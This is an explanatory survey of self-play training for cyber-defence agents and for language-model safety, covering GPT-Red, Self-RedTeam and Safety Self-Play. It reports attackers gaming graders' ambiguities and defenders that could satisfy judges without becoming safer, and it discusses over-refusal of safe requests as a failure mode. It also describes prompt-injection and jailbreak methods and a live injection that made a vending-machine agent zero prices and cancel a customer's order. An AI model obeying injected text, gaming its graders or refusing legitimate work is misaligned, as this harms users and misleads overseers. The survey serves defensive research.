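ACDZero searches without calling CybORG, the CAGE simulator, and CyberWorld plays its imagined games without calling CyberWheel. But both systems learned their models from games in those simulators, so the models also learned any unrealistic rules the simulators contain. The attackers in those games followed scripts.

Whether a system could train outside a simulator depends on how much practice it needs. ACDZero used about 30,000 games of 500 steps, or 15 million steps. At 30 seconds a step, the speed of Le and Stadler's emulated water plant, that would take 14 years. CyberWorld's 3,600 steps would take 30 hours, and its full budget about 18 days. CyberWorld needs so few steps that training on real software is plausible, although nobody has yet trained it that way.

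Du and Kiekintveld (2026) note that, in the original CybORG report, policies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time in the matching emulation. Their related system, *FOE-Dreamer*, skips the simulator and trains on an emulated network of eight hosts, which run real services with real vulnerabilities. Scripted users browse, log in and copy files throughout. Every five seconds the defender can isolate a host, reboot it, increase its logging, plant a decoy or wait. Eight copies of the network ran in parallel for three days, which allows at most about 415,000 steps in total.

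The experiments used two scripted attackers. A cautious one leaves a host as soon as something looks like a decoy, while an opportunistic one may carry on if the target is valuable. The same decoy can therefore drive off one attacker but not the other. FOE-Dreamer divides its hidden state into three parts, which represent the effects of the defender's actions, ordinary user activity and the attacker's recent behaviour. The third part is trained to predict the attacker's next action and target. During training, the emulated network provides the correct answers, which removes the ambiguity in the decoy example. After training, the defender infers the attacker's behaviour from its own observations.

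| Defender | Against the cautious attacker | Against the opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| No separate part for user activity | −62 | −48 |
| One undivided hidden state | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow, a model-free method | −102 | −76 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |

An undivided world model outperformed Rainbow, and dividing the model improved performance by about the same amount again. Part of that second gain comes from the attacker's recorded actions, which Rainbow and the undivided model did not receive. The division is also imperfect, because the defender interrupts user activity when it isolates or reboots a host.

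FOE-Dreamer shows that a defender can learn within days from running software. It still needed a network that the researchers could reset and copy, and attacks that they had scripted. Du and Kiekintveld explicitly exclude attackers who adapt to the defender.

### Tests against learned attackers

Graph-based defenders can cope with small changes in a scripted attacker. In CAGE 2, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested its defender against a slower version of one of the two standard attackers. The defender scored about as well as before or slightly better. The competition's winning entry, which chooses between specialist policies, picked the wrong specialist and did much worse.

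Attackers that learn are a harder test. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to plan attacks inside CAGE 4 and CyberWheel, with rewards based on the results. The defenders stayed fixed, as KataGo did in the adversary experiments. Scores worsened by an average of 628% across four learned CAGE 4 defenders. A retrained copy of KEEP fell from −202 to −2,084, and CyberWheel's PPO defender lost more than 99% of its reward.

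*No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) tested learned attackers against H-MARL Expert, a defence with a better standard score than ACDZero. One of these attackers disrupted the network in 68.5% of 200 games, and the defence detected it only about once in nine games.

Neither study tested ACDZero or CyberWorld, and their learned models give little reason to expect them to do much better than the defenders that were tested. ACDZero's search does not model an attacker who chooses the most damaging reply, and CyberWorld trains against whatever attacker appears in its recorded games. If the attacker changed, both would keep planning against the old one until new data corrected the model.

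A learned model could still help by making that correction quick. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trains new attacker policies when attackers gain new actions, then adapts the defender's policies to them. Repeating that cycle takes a lot of training, so a defender that learns in thousands of steps instead of millions would help. CyberWorld's runs all started from scratch, so they do not show whether a model trained on one attacker speeds up learning against the next. Masukawa and colleagues leave learned attackers and emulated networks to future work.

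## Self-play between language models: OpenAI's GPT-Red

ACDZero and CyberWorld practised against scripted attackers. In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger system in which the attacker and the defenders are language models, and both sides learn. It focuses on prompt injection, in which text in a language model's input makes the model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. The text can come from the person chatting with the model (a direct injection) or from a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for somebody else (an indirect injection).

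Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Human red-teamers find real faults, but they cannot write enough varied attacks to fill a training run. According to OpenAI, earlier automated methods tended to repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that did not work. By December 2025 the company was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its web-browsing agent (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) presents a general-purpose attacker that trains by self-play.

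### The training loop

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Choose a task and a defender. The task might be to answer a question using a web search. The program also chooses where the attack will go and what it should achieve, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. Practise. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on that defender, reads what the defender did and revises the attack. The training discards these trial runs and keeps only the final attempt.
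3. Check the attack. Programs and other language models test whether the final attack obeys the rules. An attack that breaks them earns no reward.
4. Score both sides. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on from that point. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
5. Update both. Each model learns from its own reward.

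Unlike the players' scores in Go, the attacker's and defender's scores usually don't sum to zero. A defender that has to summarise ten emails might ignore an injected instruction but still write a bad summary, so neither side succeeds. If the defender were scored only on resisting attacks, it could do well by refusing to open any email.

The rules in step 3 describe what a real attacker could plausibly control. GPT-Red may change a small set of unprotected files or one tool response, which is the text the defender gets back when it runs a search or opens a message. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the content it is about to change. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require a particular format.

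### The defender as its own simulator

GPT-Red finds out what an attack would do by running the defender, much as AlphaZero used the rules of Go to find out what a move would do. Each trial returns the defender's full response, often with the probabilities it gave to each piece of text, plus comments from judge models. The attacker therefore doesn't need a learned model of the defender. YouTube's rate controller had a similar advantage because it trained with the real encoder.

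Because language models are software, the program can also reset the defender to its state before an attack and try a different attack, much as a Go program returns to an earlier position.

The tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training, which already covered web browsing, email, calendars and programming. Wallace and colleagues adapted them by interrupting the defender at one point and letting GPT-Red edit what the defender would read next. This gave them a wide range of realistic situations without building each one from scratch, and the defenders practised resisting attacks in the kind of work they would later do. Other tasks used images, or conversations in which GPT-Red tried to obtain help that the defender should refuse (a jailbreak).

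The repeated trials are a form of search. In one experiment, the researchers gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to the defender, which it could use to make separate attempts or to refine a single attack. Refinement succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red later learned to write short programs that tested many variations at once.

The full run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented safety training run.

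### Why one opponent was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, since it had little to gain from trying others while one kept winning. The researchers prevented this by training it against many defenders, especially models that were good at resisting different kinds of attack. No single attack beat them all, so GPT-Red had to probe each one for weaknesses. AlphaStar's league also relied on a varied population of opponents.

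To check that the attacker was adapting to each defender, Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks that had worked against each defender on the other eight. These attacks did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them.

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. To check for this, the researchers saved the attacker and the defender at several stages of a run and tested attackers from each stage against defenders from the others. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders. In a cycle, late attackers would have failed against some early defenders.

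During the run, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to stop a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early, and more elaborate ones only later.

The researchers also asked whether the attacker needed to learn at all. They trained defenders against three kinds of opponent:

- a frozen language model that wrote attacks from a prompt
- the same kind of frozen model with the ability to try its attacks on the defender and refine them
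- an attacker trained by self-play

Defenders that faced the trained attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on tests they had not trained on. Training only the attacker also worked badly. Those attackers did well against the defender they had trained on, but they did worse against others and were more likely to repeat the same attacks.

Most of this evidence comes from controlled experiments on direct injections, with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. Many of the tasks had rules that a program could check, such as never revealing a secret number. The experiments support GPT-Red's design choices but do not measure how much each one contributed to the full-scale run.

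### GPT-Red against people and a real machine

In late 2025 a public competition invited people to attack AI agents with indirect prompt injections. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios, which GPT-Red had not seen in training, and ran GPT-Red against the older model GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

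Access to the defender explains part of that gap. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it could not query the defender and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. In ten tests of extracting data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier ones and then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued.

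The most realistic test involved Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and developed its attack on a simulated copy. It then used the attack on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

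The attack transferred from simulation to a real system, as the plasma controller did, but the gap was probably much smaller because the simulated agent closely matched the real one. The result also covers only one system. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards when it published the result.

### What happened to the defenders

OpenAI uses GPT-Red to make its products harder to attack. It keeps GPT-Red internal and trains the models it releases on GPT-Red's attacks. According to Wallace and colleagues, earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, was the first trained on attacks from the full GPT-Red.

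To test whether GPT-5.6 had learned more than a list of known attacks, the researchers kept some material out of its training. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all programming tasks with extensive tool use. GPT-5.6's success rate at resisting attacks rose above 50% on every test and reached 89% on the best. These are useful gains on difficult material, but on the test where GPT-5.6 did worst, nearly half the attacks still worked.

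The failure rate was lower in the re-run of the public competition, where fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. None of the original human-written attacks worked. The grader had counted one as a success, but a person corrected the error.

The 4% is not directly comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, because the 84% is the share of scenarios that GPT-Red eventually broke. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the measure behind the 4% as successful attacks divided by total queries to the defender. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once 44% of the time. The real figure would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios.

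In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it trained in the same way. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections: attempts that succeeded | 0.05% | 0.01% |
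| GPT-Red's indirect injections: attempts that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's indirect injections: at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, selected the 1,810 attacks in the last row from its own public competitions, so this row is the least tied to OpenAI's methods. The improvement is clear there too, but a persistent attacker still has a realistic chance of succeeding against the newer model. TechRepublic cautions that the success rates on GPT-Red's attacks are not the probability of a breach in real use, since that probability depends on what an agent has permission to do.

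A model can resist attacks by doing less. OpenAI tested for this and reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and carried out legitimate requests as readily as before.

The gains were smaller on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks, where Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had trained less. On jailbreaks over several messages, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this result directional because it was still revising the test. GPT-6 Astra later improved on jailbreaks, including those from attackers not used in its training.

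### Self-RedTeam: one model on both sides

Academic groups had already tried self-play on smaller models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, which deals with jailbreaks and uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, and the defender answers the rewritten version. Each role can reason before it writes, and the other never sees that reasoning.

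A separate judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender loses points for giving a harmful answer and for refusing a harmless request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe. Suppose a plain refusal always scores zero. The defender could refuse everything, so at equilibrium its average score is at least zero. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, with a score below zero, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time and pushing the average below zero. But at an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy.

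The proof depends on the judge's definition of "safe" and on reaching an exact equilibrium, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult in practice. The actual training also added other rewards, such as one for using the right format.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B, one of the five models they trained. "Fixed attacks" means that only the defender learned, from a set of existing prompts. Both trained versions also practised on ordinary conversations.

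| Test prompts | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play did better on three of the four and no better on the fourth. Without the ordinary conversations, self-play cut the WildJailbreak figure to 27.2%, but the model's answers to everyday requests won only 21% of comparisons with GPT-4o's, down from 37%. With those conversations, they won 38%.

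Attackers that adapt over several messages remained a serious problem. One such method succeeded against 76% of its targets before training and 66% afterwards.

Self-RedTeam also measured the collapse that OpenAI observed. When only the attacker learned, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic out of a list of 35. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and Liu and colleagues calculate that the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. One learning defender therefore helped, although OpenAI found that self-play with one defender often collapsed too. These findings are compatible because 4.6 tactics out of 35 is still a narrow range.

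### Safety Self-Play: replaying past failures

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang et al., January 2026) introduced Safety Self-Play, which also uses one model as both attacker and defender but adds a memory. A judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (complete failure), and the two rewards always add up to 1. A score of 2 gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75.

The model may forget how to handle an old attack while it learns about new ones. The system therefore stores the goals at which the attacker failed and the attacks that the defender failed to stop. It chooses which to replay with a formula that resembles the selection rule in AlphaGo Zero's tree search:

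$$\text{priority} = (1 - \bar r) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n + 1}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the latest reward on that case, $n$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ is the number of stored cases and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $N$ is 100 and $c$ is 0.5. A case with a reward of 0.1, replayed eight times, has a priority of 0.9 + 0.36 = 1.26. A case with a reward of 0.4, never replayed, has a priority of 0.6 + 1.07 = 1.67, so the system replays it first, even though the model does better on it. The system deletes a case once its reward passes a threshold.

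On Qwen2.5-7B, six published attack methods succeeded between 38.6% and 94.5% of the time before training and between 1.3% and 3.0% afterwards. After training without replay, they succeeded 4.3% to 5.8% of the time, so replay helped, but most of the reduction came from self-play. The effect of the priority formula was less consistent. On another model, Mistral3-8B, replay without the formula defended slightly better against three of the six attacks.

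These low figures came with drawbacks. The trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of the safe requests in a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. That was the lowest rate among the five defences compared, but the comparison did not include the original model. The training used only harmful goals, and its reward, unlike Self-RedTeam's, did not penalise refusing harmless requests. The model's score on general knowledge questions also fell, from 79.5% to 72.6%.

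The results of the two academic systems and GPT-Red cannot be ranked against one another, because the attacks, judges and models all differ.

### What the game leaves out

The rules of Go determine who has won, whereas GPT-Red's designers decide what counts as an attack, and GPT-Red practises only within their definition. Someone who controls several web pages and an email at the same time could do things that the single-response rule forbids. The rule is useful because an attacker without limits could win by altering parts of the system that no outsider can reach. But robustness to attacks within the rules is weaker evidence of robustness to attacks outside them.

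The scoring can also be wrong. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguities in a task's wording or in the program that graded it. The attacker then earns a reward for exploiting a flaw in the test, and the defender learns from a false failure. OpenAI later revised the grading of its direct injection tests to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit.

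Judge models bring a similar risk, because a defender might learn to score well with the judge without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues tested for this by training with one judge and scoring with another. The model still did better on 8 of 11 measures than the version trained with the scoring judge. The gains also mostly held on benchmarks that used other judges or fixed labels. These results are good evidence against simple overfitting, but they cannot reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

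Wallace and colleagues state that, despite its results, GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may find situations or classes of attack that it misses. Wang and colleagues describe a similar limit in Safety Self-Play, whose attacks depend on the harmful goals it starts with and on what the underlying model can invent.

Each repaired version of KataGo lost to a newly trained adversary. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, GPT-Red could adjust its attacks by trial and error, but its training had ended before GPT-5.6 was trained on those attacks. Training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.
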